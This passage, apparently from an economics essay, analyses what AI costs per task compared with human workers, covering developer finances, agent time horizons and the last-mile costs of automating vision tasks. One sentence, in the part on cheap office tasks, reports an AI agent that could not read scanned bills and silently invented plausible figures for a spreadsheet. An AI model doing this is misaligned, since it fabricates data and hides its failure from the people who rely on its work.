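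OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an article in the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites press reports of the company's audited accounts, which show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion by August 2026, about three times the rate of a year earlier. Even so, a company with costs like those cannot cut its margins to zero for long.

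### Competition from open-weight models

A developer that needs more money cannot simply raise its prices, because its customers can leave. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who calls the risk of business customers moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". According to a consultant cited in the same article, one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, which would make most finance directors look for alternatives.

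The main alternatives are open-weight models, whose developers publish the file of numbers that makes up the model so that others can run it. A customer or hosting company then pays for the chips and electricity but contributes little or nothing to the cost of training. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. The gap varies by field, and in October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills.

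A three-month lead may be worth paying for when a task needs the very best model, but it usually isn't for sorting refund requests. Once an open-weight model can do a task well enough, competition between hosts should push the price towards the running cost, from the table's $0.50 column towards its $0.30 column. Low-return work gains the most from this because its savings are the first to disappear when there is a mark-up.

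The effect on Anthropic's prices has been small so far. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, or a little over 3%, between the second and third quarters. Customers evidently still pay extra for models they consider better, easier to use, or safer to buy.

Competition of this kind may also lead investors to fund fewer new models. If a developer can charge a premium for only a few months before a free model catches up, it has little time to recover what it spent. Companies that publish free models find it even harder to recover their spending. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in the Epoch AI cybersecurity comparison, spent more than 11 times its revenue in the first half of 2025. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of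 the money for their work comes from sources other than customers, and that funding could stop.

### What happens if the investors stop paying?

The lowest AI prices on the market are below the cost of serving customers, according to *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note from PitchBook, which sells data on private companies. The note argues that private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) covers the difference. PitchBook also describes OpenAI and Anthropic as defending their more expensive products. The subsidy is therefore at the cheap end of the market, which fits with Anthropic's margins.

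Low-return uses probably depend on the cheapest products, so the end of the subsidy would affect them most. Suppose the $0.50 attempt costs $1.00 to run, and the price rises to match. The firm paying $24 an hour would still save $3.75 on each refund request and would be very unlikely to go back to people. The firm paying $12 would save $1.25, while the firm paying $3 would spend almost twice as much on the AI as it would on staff.

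Investors became more nervous in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. The largest cloud companies also have less spare cash. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

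A fall in share prices does not necessarily end funding. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's building programme as a test case and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That was in August, before the worst of the falls, so the conclusion deserves less weight now.

If the money did run out, AI companies would first stop selling at a loss and drop their plans for larger models. Existing models would remain, because their files do not wear out and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people all over the world have already downloaded.

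The data centres would remain too, at least for a few years. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If it wore out in five years, it would cost $8.5 billion a year in total, with operation making up only about a tenth of that. The construction cost would be sunk, like the training cost, so an owner that went bankrupt might sell the data centre for a fraction of what it cost to build. The buyer could then rent out the chips for far less than the first owner had to charge and still make money.

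A collapse in AI investment could make existing models cheaper to run for a time, if there were enough chips to meet demand. A firm that already uses AI to handle refund requests might see its costs rise when the subsidies end and then fall again. A laundry still waiting for an AI that can fold towels reliably would not benefit from cheap chips, because nobody would be paying to develop one.

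## What does AI cost for each piece of work it completes?

The refund example assumed that one attempt at a request costs $0.50 in computing. The actual cost varies because developers charge by the token, and the number of tokens in an attempt depends on the task, the model and how the firm has set it up.

Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes. A chatbot that reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and customer records and writes a 500-token reply costs a little over 2 cents. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using other software, and it usually rereads the whole record of its work at each step. If the agent also starts with 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 to the record, including 500 that the agent writes, a 20-step attempt costs $1.59 and a 40-step attempt costs $5.58, more than three times as much.

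Many providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text the model has just read. With that discount, the 20-step attempt costs 41 cents and the 40-step attempt $1.05, so longer tasks still cost more per step.

### From an attempt to an accepted result

In the break-even rule, an accepted result costs (c + r)/p. Leaving out the review cost gives a measure known as "cost-of-pass", which METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes in a July 2026 guide to such measures. The guide also describes a version that uses either the best-value model or a human expert for each problem, whichever is cheaper.

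A firm that hands a piece to a person after one failed AI attempt, at a cost of H per piece, pays c + r + (1 − p)H on average. Whether the firm does this or keeps retrying, using AI costs less than using a person exactly when p is higher than (c + r)/H. This means the acceptance rate must exceed the cost of one checked attempt as a share of the human's cost.

*GDPval* puts the cost of the human's work at $361 and the cost of a review at $86. At those costs, a model had to win about 24% of its comparisons with the human to be worth using. The table applies both policies to four OpenAI models, using the savings that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated.

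| Model | Win rate | Computing per attempt | One try, then a person | Retry until it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $400 | $680 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $340 | $300 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $320 | $250 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $310 | $220 |

GPT-5 used about eleven times as much computing per task as GPT-4o but was by far the better value. The model with the lowest computing cost is the only one in the table that loses money.

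Small gains in quality would also save far more than cheaper tokens here. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate 5 percentage points by instructing it to check its files and formatting thoroughly. Under the retry policy, going from 39% to 44% would save about $25 per task, while making the computing free would save about $2.

These figures could be too high or too low. A reviewer who tells the model what went wrong will probably get a better second attempt, and offices review human work too, which the comparison leaves out. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

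The results are similar for cheaper, shorter tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four AI agents on 16 office tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent running on GPT-4o cost $0.94 and one running on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'.

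Suppose the $2.39 agent succeeds 40% of the time. It saves money over a $24.79 freelancer as long as checking an attempt costs less than about $7.50, or 30% of the freelancer's fee. Checking may cost more than that, because some of the agents' failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. To catch that, the reviewer has to read the bills, which is most of the original task.

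People who handed whole tasks to AI tools in the same experiment worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used none, partly because of the time they spent checking and debugging. People who used AI for one step of the task worked 24.3% faster. The experiment had only 48 workers, so these percentages are not precise, but they suggest that review can take up all the time AI saves.

### What a higher acceptance rate is worth

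Acceptance rates have risen much faster than the cost of review has fallen. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

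If 2.5% of attempts are acceptable, a client needs an average of 40 attempts for each acceptable project. At 41.3%, the client needs about 2.4. If each attempt costs $10 in computing and $20 to check, the cost of an accepted project falls from $1,200 to $73, even though token prices and the reviewer's pay stay the same.

Raising the acceptance rate saves the most attempts when the rate is low, because the average number of attempts per accepted project is one divided by the rate. Going from 2.5% to 5% saves 20 attempts per accepted project, while going from 41.3% to 43.8% saves about a seventh of an attempt.

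If retrying doesn't help, a client might try the agent once and pay a freelancer $200 if the agent's work is rejected. At a 2.5% acceptance rate, the client pays $225 on average, which is $25 more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, the client pays $147 on average and saves $53, though this is less than the saving when retries succeed.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

Token prices have fallen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model that cost $0.10, or 600 times less, in February 2025. But prices vary so much between models, from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, that the average price is a poor guide to the cost of a particular task. A model with a lower token price may not cost less per task if it uses ten times as many tokens.

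A better measure is the cost of reaching a given score on a test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated this by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price at the time, for models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. It also fell about 5-fold a year on a test of fixing software bugs, but that estimate rests on only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

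Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price per token of reaching a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and score. That estimate ignored the number of tokens used, so it missed the growing length of the models' reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) no longer treats those figures as ideal evidence, and puts the fall in cost at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

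In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold over those eight months.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, which include training small models to match larger ones, and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition. Competition seems to have increased since. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes the three largest AI companies starting to compete on price within weeks of one another in summer 2026.

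Gartner (2026) forecasts a much slower fall because it holds the model's size fixed instead of its ability. It expects a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to cost its provider over 90% less to run in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years is only about 1.6-fold a year, so most of the faster fall must come from getting the same work out of smaller models, which may not continue forever. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size are too small to be capable agents. It adds that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and to perform better on tests than in use.

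*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of achieving the highest scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This difference may be the paper's most important result for low-return work. Much cheap office work needs only modest ability, so the cost of using AI for it may fall at the slower rate. At 1.7-fold a year, a $0.50 attempt would take more than four years to fall to 5 cents. But the slow decline matters only if $0.50 was too much to begin with, and it was not at most wages in rich countries.

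### Why the bill can rise anyway

The cost of a fixed score fell, but the cost of the best available score rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can be true. If the price of computing falls tenfold, but a slightly better result needs a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much as before. On the science questions, about half of the apparent progress came with higher spending, so scores improved about half as fast for a fixed budget.

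Agents push bills up for a similar reason. CBINEWS's *AI推理越来越便宜，你的Agent却越来越贵* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports Gartner's estimate that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot on the same kind of task. Gartner also expects the cost of running agents to grow more than fivefold within two years, even as tokens get cheaper. This helps explain why companies overrun their token budgets despite falling prices.

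A firm with a simple task can avoid most of this. If a 2025 model answers refund requests well enough, the firm can keep using it or move to a smaller model that does the job equally well, and its bill should fall. Its bill rises if it always moves to the newest model or lets an agent take fifty steps on a task that needs three. Rising bills are therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do work cheaply, since they mostly reflect firms buying harder work or more work.

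### What an hour of an agent's work costs

The evidence on hard tasks is more disputed. METR gives agents software tasks and records how long each takes a human expert. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons have grown from a few seconds to many hours since 2019, but they measure what a model can do when it has as much computing as it can usefully use.

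In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined what that computing cost. He took a METR chart that showed how each model's horizon grew with its budget, and divided the budget by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human-equivalent work. On this chart, a human engineer cost about $120 an hour, whatever the length of the task.

xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest and $13 an hour where its performance began to level off. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete half of the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. These prices are for an agent that fails half of the time, so the cost per success is higher.

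Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that progress at the frontier was becoming like Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical, and that real use of agents would increasingly lag behind METR's trend. He warned against relying on how close o3 and GPT-5 came to the human wage, because METR had only estimated their prices from those of o1, an older and more expensive model.

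METR also publishes records of individual runs, which support a very different conclusion. On the tasks that recent models completed and that were about as long as each model's horizon, computing typically cost about 3% of what the human cost. That ratio has not risen as horizons have grown from minutes to hours. A spending limit also barely slows progress. If each task may cost no more than 1/32 of what a human would charge, the horizon still doubles about every three months.

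The two methods give different hourly costs because Ord's divides the budget needed for the hardest tasks by the agent's overall horizon, while the other divides each task's cost by that task's own length. Suppose an agent completes a typical 90-minute task for $1.29, which is about what GPT-5 cost on tasks of one to two hours. Its 90-minute horizon also depends on occasional success at four-hour tasks, which may need a budget of $10. Ord's method divides that $10 by the 90-minute horizon and gets $6.67 an hour, which makes ordinary tasks look expensive. The 90-minute task actually cost 86 cents an hour, and even the four-hour task cost only $2.50 an hour.

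The 3% figure is biased in the other direction, because it counts only successes, and agents tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. A firm pays for failures too. If half of the attempts fail, and each failure uses up the whole $10 limit, a success costs $11.29 on average, or about $7.50 an hour, which is close to what Ord's method gives. But $11.29 is still only about 6% of the engineer's $180, and a firm could reduce it by setting a tighter limit.

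The choice of prices matters even more than the method. With later price estimates, Ord's approach gives between $5 and $59 an hour for the models in METR's records, all below the human's $120. This evidence suggests that computing rarely made agents more expensive than engineers on tasks the agents could do. Ord is still right that near the limit of each model's ability, the last bit of performance can cost many times more than the rest. Epoch AI adds that Ord looked only at the best models of their time, while users who wait get the same ability for much less.

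### Why long tasks are different

All of this leaves out review, which is a serious omission for long tasks because the agent has more chances to go wrong and the reviewer has more to read.

In the simplest model, an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of work. An agent with a five-hour horizon then completes 50% of five-hour tasks, 25% of ten-hour tasks and 0.4% of forty-hour tasks. The average number of attempts per success is 2^(t/T), where t is the length of the task and T is the horizon. The number of attempts therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of hiring a person grows only in proportion to it.

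A version in which the agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on fits METR's data about equally well. The number of attempts is then 2^((t/T)^κ), where κ = 1 gives the simple model and a lower κ means the failure rate drops faster. Estimates of κ are about 0.6 to 0.9 for strong models and about 0.37 for people, who get to know a job while doing it. These estimates rest on few long tasks, where the two versions differ most.

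The table assumes a five-hour horizon, a computing cost of $17.60 per hour of human-equivalent work, and a wage of $150 an hour for everyone. It also assumes that reviewing the AI's work takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task.

| Length of task | Person | AI, constant failure rate | AI, falling failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | $55 | $60 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $1,154 | $998 |
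| 16 hours | $2,400 | $6,999 | $3,641 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $487,000 | $37,172 |

The computing price is high compared with METR's records, but lowering it would not make AI cheaper than a person for the week-long task. Even with free computing and a falling failure rate, review alone would cost about $23,400, nearly four times the person's pay. A longer horizon helps far more. With a 20-hour horizon and computing still at $17.60, the week-long task costs $5,871, just under the human price. Horizons have been doubling every few months, so the five-hour figure is already out of date.

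Firms can also avoid part of the problem by splitting a long task into pieces and checking each one, if the task divides cleanly. Some work can be checked automatically, as when a program is run against tests, which is probably one reason coding agents were the first to sell well.

Much low-return work consists of short tasks, at the other end of the table. A refund request takes a person 15 minutes, and an agent with a five-hour horizon should complete more than 90% of tasks that short under either version of the model. The exponential growth of costs is a reason not to give agents large, valuable projects, but it matters little for small, cheap tasks unless an employer wants one agent to run a shop for a week without supervision.

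### The expenditure horizon

Some work, such as making a program faster, has no fixed end point, so its cost can be judged by how much improvement a given sum buys. METR (2026) proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, which is the amount of spending at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy for budgets below that amount, and the human for budgets above it.

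METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by spring 2026. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by an AI model to work out that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

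METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend on computing and experiments over five days, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when METR re-ran their solutions, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

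The agents made the easy gains early and then slowed down. They mostly adjusted settings, which the contest's maintainer called "fiddling with knobs". The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas but rejected others as too fragile, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target. Human contestants had put in about $250,000 of work in total, so METR judged that agents working alone had made little difference to the contest.

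The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120 if a 1% gain costs a person only $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test came too early to include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The measure gives no result once an agent beats people at every budget, because there is no longer a point where the two cost the same.

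The agents were competitive on small budgets and fell behind on large ones. Many people expect the reverse from the claim that cheap tasks will stay with humans longest, although an engineer's 16 hours of work on a training program is not low-return work.

### Is low-value work automated last?

*UpBench* tests this more directly, with 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. It assigns each way of doing a job an expected value of s × V − c, where s is the chance of success, V is the value of a successful result, and c is the cost. A more reliable but more expensive method is better than a cheaper one when V exceeds the difference in cost divided by the difference in success rate.

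Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs alone and 51.2% after one round of feedback from a human expert. With the same feedback, GPT-5 rose from 19.6% to 33.5%. If the feedback costs $10 per job, it is worth paying for only when the job is worth more than about $87 with Claude or $71 with GPT-5. For jobs worth less than that, the unassisted attempt is better value, even though it fails more often.

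The same rule can compare the AI with a person. Suppose the AI costs $2 per job and succeeds 40% of the time, while a freelancer charges $15 and succeeds 95% of the time. The AI is worth using once a job is worth $5, and the freelancer once it is worth about $16, but the freelancer is the better choice only above about $24. In this case, the lower-value jobs, those worth between $5 and $24, are automated first.

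But the result reverses easily. If the freelancer charges $3 instead of $15, the freelancer is the better choice for every job worth doing. The same is true if the freelancer charges $15 but fitting the AI to the client's files adds $5 to the cost of each job. Low-value work therefore comes last mainly where the worker is cheap or each small batch of work needs its own set-up.

The AI also has to be good at low-paid work, and in 2025 it was often better at higher-paid work. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 68% of the web and software jobs in *UpBench* on its own, but only 21% of the administrative support jobs, which usually pay much less. The benchmark includes only simple jobs with clear requirements, so the gap could be different for jobs that are more complex or less clearly defined.

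As with the complaint summaries, these calculations assume that a failed job does no harm. With no set-up cost, the client gains $6 on a $20 job by using the AI and $4 by using the $15 freelancer. If each failure also does $10 of damage, the gain from the AI falls to zero and the gain from the freelancer falls to $3.50.

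## Why can a small task cost more to automate than it saves?

In the example with the $15 freelancer, the AI stopped being worth using once fitting it to the client's files added $5 to each job, more than twice what the AI itself cost. That $5 is a last-mile cost, the cost of fitting a general AI system to one workplace's data, equipment and quality standards. Last-mile costs are mostly fixed, so they add the most per job to tasks that a firm rarely does.

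### The small bakery

Svanberg et al. illustrate the problem with the example of a bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. The bakers check their ingredients by eye, which a camera with computer vision (software that interprets images) could in principle do instead. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so automating this could save the bakery about $14,000 a year.

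A vision system costs far more than that. The researchers estimated engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Even a "bare-bones" version, in which data and computing are free and two engineers work on it part-time, costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. Its maintenance alone is more than eight times the yearly saving.

Under the study's assumptions, the computing needed to run the software costs 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaces, or about $240 a year for the bakery. That is so little that the owner would make the same decision even if computing were free.

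Even the $14,000 saving may be hard to realize. Six percent of an eight-hour day is 29 minutes per baker, so the owner still needs all five bakers and gains only if they use the extra time well. The 6% is also approximate because it comes from O\*NET's ratings of how important each task is to the job, not from timing bakers.

### From one bakery to the whole economy

Svanberg and colleagues repeated this calculation for every task in the US economy that computer vision might take over. They went through O\*NET by hand and found 420 such tasks, 414 of them in non-farm businesses. They left out tasks that need much more than sight, such as driving, and tasks whose standards change each time, such as checking how costumes look on stage in a new production.

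They then surveyed people who knew each job, about nine per task on average. They mainly asked how often a worker could make mistakes on the task and "still be considered qualified to do it". The answers set the accuracy a machine would need. That accuracy has a large effect on cost, because the number of labelled images needed to train a vision system rises steeply with it.

The cost of the AI over an assumed life of five years is

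**C = E + D + T + Σ [ (U + D′) / 1.05ᵗ + (R + T′) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ ]**, summed over t = 0 to 4,

where

- E is the engineering work to build the system;
- D is the cost of the first set of images and labels;
- T is the computing for the first round of training;
- U is the engineers' yearly upkeep;
- D′ and T′ are the yearly cost of new data and retraining, which the system needs because its accuracy slips as conditions change;
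- R is the yearly running cost.

The 1.05 reflects a 5% discount rate, which makes a dollar next year worth slightly less than a dollar today. The 1.22 reflects the assumption that computing gets cheaper every year. T and T′ cover only adapting an existing vision model to the task, so there is no cost for developing a model from scratch.

The human cost is the pay for the time spent on the task, plus 45% for benefits and other employment costs, discounted in the same way. Automation is worthwhile if C is lower than the human cost.

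A baker's ingredient checks cost about $4,170 a year with benefits included, or about $19,000 over five years after discounting. Building and maintaining the full system costs $2.87 million over the same period, excluding data and computing. A bakery would therefore need about 150 bakers to break even, a threshold called the system's minimum viable scale. With the bare-bones system it would need about 40. An industrial bakery might have that many, but a neighbourhood bakery would not.

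### How much was worth automating?

Vision tasks account for 1.6% of US non-farm pay. Svanberg et al. found that firms acting alone would profit from automating the tasks that make up 23% of that share, or about 0.4% of all non-farm pay. About 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, and 8% include one that is worth automating.

The figure is low mainly because of small firms. The median employee works at a firm where almost no vision task is worth automating. A company with 5,000 staff, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Even a company the size of Walmart would leave about 15% of its vision work to people.

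The study's least reliable number is probably the $1,765,000 for engineering, which comes from a single IBM project that built a forecasting system rather than a vision system. Six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each accounted for $1.44 million of that cost. A cheaper contractor would clearly change the calculation for a particular firm.

The researchers tried cutting engineering costs by 80%, and separately tried cheaper data, lower accuracy and other changes. None of these raised the national total from 23% to more than 33%. The bare-bones version, which cuts nearly everything at once, raised it to 49%. Doubling the value of the work, because a machine might do it better, raised it only to 30%.

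The savings from automation vary so much between tasks that some would justify a system costing more than $100 million and others would not justify one costing $1,000. Each tenfold cut in cost therefore makes only a limited number of new tasks worth automating, which is why automation takes decades to spread in the study's projections.

The evidence on accuracy is also incomplete. About 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy, but the cost data stop at 95%, so the researchers had to extrapolate the costs above that level. Survey respondents may have only a vague idea of their own error rates.

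### Leaving part of the task to a person

The 23% estimate assumes all-or-nothing automation, in which a firm buys a system only if it is as accurate as a barely acceptable worker. Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, allow the firm to buy a less accurate system and have a person do the rest of the work.

To see what extra accuracy costs, researchers trained a vision model in 80 set-ups and fitted a curve to the results. For a task with two possible answers, a small system trained on 25,000 images would save about 80% of the labour. A model 20 times larger, with four times as many images and five times as much training, would save 91%. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same upgrade would raise the saving from 35% to 75%.

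A firm should keep paying for accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves. It can reach that point early on an easy task, because a small system already automates most of the labour. A small system may save too little on a hard task to be worth buying.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to convert accuracy into hours of labour saved. A task's entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions someone has to answer to finish it.

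Suppose a warehouse worker sorts returned goods into eight equally common bins. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right bin, because each one halves the number of options. If an AI narrows the choice to two bins, only one question remains, so by this measure the AI has saved two thirds of the labour.

The measure also accounts for human mistakes. If a typical worker sends some goods to the wrong bin, and this amounts to leaving half a question unanswered, the whole task counts as only 2.5 questions. The same AI would then save 80% of the labour. In general, the share of labour saved is the uncertainty the AI removes divided by the uncertainty a typical worker removes.

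Psychology experiments give this some support. Since the 1950s, they have found that people take longer to choose in proportion to the entropy of the choice. But most of those experiments timed quick decisions. A warehouse worker also has to pick up each item, turn it over and walk to a bin, and a shorter list of bins saves none of that time. The measure also leaves out the time it takes to check whether the AI's list is right.

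The team surveyed 3,778 people to find the typical error rate for each task. It used GPT-4o to estimate how complicated the tasks were, and five researchers checked the answers. Inspecting a light truck, for example, involves about 20 yes-or-no checks, such as whether there is enough oil. A vision system can't do the parts that require listening to the engine or feeling the tyres. Identifying an animal is a single question with hundreds of possible answers.

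Airport security screeners have many simple vision tasks, which take up about 24% of their working time. If each industry shared its systems, it would be worth fully automating nearly all of that work. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two vision tasks, but AI would save less than half of that time, and neither task would be worth automating fully.

Li and colleagues found that, for firms acting alone, automation was worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for vision work. Partial automation accounted for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4.

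Partial automation offers small firms limited help. A less accurate system needs less data and computing, but the model assumes that the engineers cost the same, about $3.5 million over five years. The bakery would have to pay that full amount even for a system that did only half of the checking, and more than 99.99% of firms would buy no vision system at all.

### Why 23% and 11% are not comparable

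The two studies measure different things, so the second figure doesn't mean that automation had become less attractive or that the first study's estimate was too optimistic by a factor of two.

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on a task, 70% of which depends on sight, and an AI system could save 90% of the labour on that part. The newer study counts this as $630,000 of automation out of a possible $700,000. The older one counts the whole $1 million if the system is accurate enough to replace the worker, and nothing otherwise.

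The newer study also sets a higher standard for the machine. The older survey asked for the worst error rate that an employer would tolerate, and the newer one asked for the typical rate, which is lower. The newer study's costs are also higher, because Li and colleagues raised the engineering bill to 2024 prices and assumed that firms retrain their systems six times a year instead of once. These changes reduce the share worth automating, while allowing partial automation should increase it. The studies do not separate the effects, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference.

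They agree that a firm acting alone would leave most of its vision work to people, in large part because of engineering costs.

### One system for many firms

One solution is for a single supplier to build the system and sell it to everybody. Svanberg et al. estimate that if one system did each vision task for the whole country, 88% of vision work, measured by pay, would be worth automating. Most of the gain would come from sharing within an industry. In the newer study, the figure is 96.7% for sharing within an industry group and 99.6% for sharing across the whole economy.

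Sharing also removes most of the case for partial automation. Full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of that 99.6%. Even where an industry group would choose partial automation, the average system would do 93% of the visual work. Li and colleagues say partial automation is often the best outcome in the long run, but their figures support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. If shared services spread, people would keep only a small part of the vision work.

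Both estimates assume, however, that adding another customer costs nothing except computing. In practice, somebody has to install the camera, connect the system to the bakery's records and teach the staff to use it. The table adds invented per-site costs to the older study's engineering costs, and leaves out the costs of data and computing.

| How the bakery gets its system | Cost to one bakery over five years | Bakers needed to break even |
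|---|---|---|
| Built for that bakery alone | $2.87 million | about 150 |
| Built for that bakery alone, bare-bones version | $723,000 | about 40 |
| Shared by 100 bakeries, $20,000 per site | $48,700 | 3 |
| Shared by 1,000 bakeries, $20,000 per site | $22,900 | 2 |
| Shared by 1,000 bakeries, $100,000 per site | $102,900 | 6 |

With 1,000 customers, each bakery's share of the engineering cost is only $2,900, so finding more customers barely helps. Whether automation saves money then depends almost entirely on the cost per site. The five-baker bakery saves a lot if that cost is $20,000 but loses money if it is $100,000.

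Automating a small part of a low-paid job saves little. A task that takes up 2% of the time of someone paid $30,000 costs the employer about $870 a year, so a site would need six people doing it to recover a $20,000 automation cost within five years.

Suppliers also have to spend money finding customers. Svanberg et al. cite a sales blog's estimate that as few as 20% of attempts to sell software to large companies succeed. At that rate, if each attempt costs $2,000, the supplier spends $10,000 for every customer it wins and has to recover that in the price. Some firms will not want to share the data needed to train the system, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images. Svanberg et al. therefore doubt that any supplier would quickly win more than a fraction of its market.

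### Do general models avoid the problem?

Both studies are about vision systems that engineers train for one task. Many firms now use general models, such as Claude or GPT, which can read a document or look at a photograph without special training. If the bakery could photograph its deliveries and ask a general model whether anything looked spoiled, 50,000 photographs a year at one cent each would cost $500.

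Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article by members of the older study's team, argues that the study's conclusions should still carry over to language models because they are similar enough to vision models to have similar economic effects. The older study gives the example of a manufacturer that wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No general model is likely to have seen enough of that firm's parts to label them correctly.

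Svanberg et al. accepted that language models adapt to new uses more easily than vision models, and that firms often already have the text needed to train them. They left open how many language tasks would need no extra training.

A large share of the tasks that firms have automated now seem to need no specially trained model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 people who work on AI agents already in use and studied 20 cases in depth. It found that 70% of the agents used ready-made models with written instructions and no adjustment to the model itself. For those agents, the data and training terms in the cost formula are close to zero. The survey covers only projects that reached customers or staff, so it may miss firms that needed a specially trained model and gave up.

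Running costs are also low. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the kind of tasks researchers pay people to do online. The best models got 82.5% right at an average of less than 25 cents per task, and a cheaper one got 78% right for 3 cents. These tasks have almost no last-mile cost because, unlike a bakery's work, they already come as text on a screen, with instructions written for strangers.

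Even if data and computing were free, a company would still have to pay engineers. This is roughly the older study's bare-bones case, in which tasks making up half of vision pay were still not worth automating. Engineering may also be getting cheaper, because AI can now write much of the code. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) suggests that doctors could use coding agents to develop medical AI models without a team of developers. Its experiments did not include a comparison with an ordinary development team, so they do not show how much money this would save.

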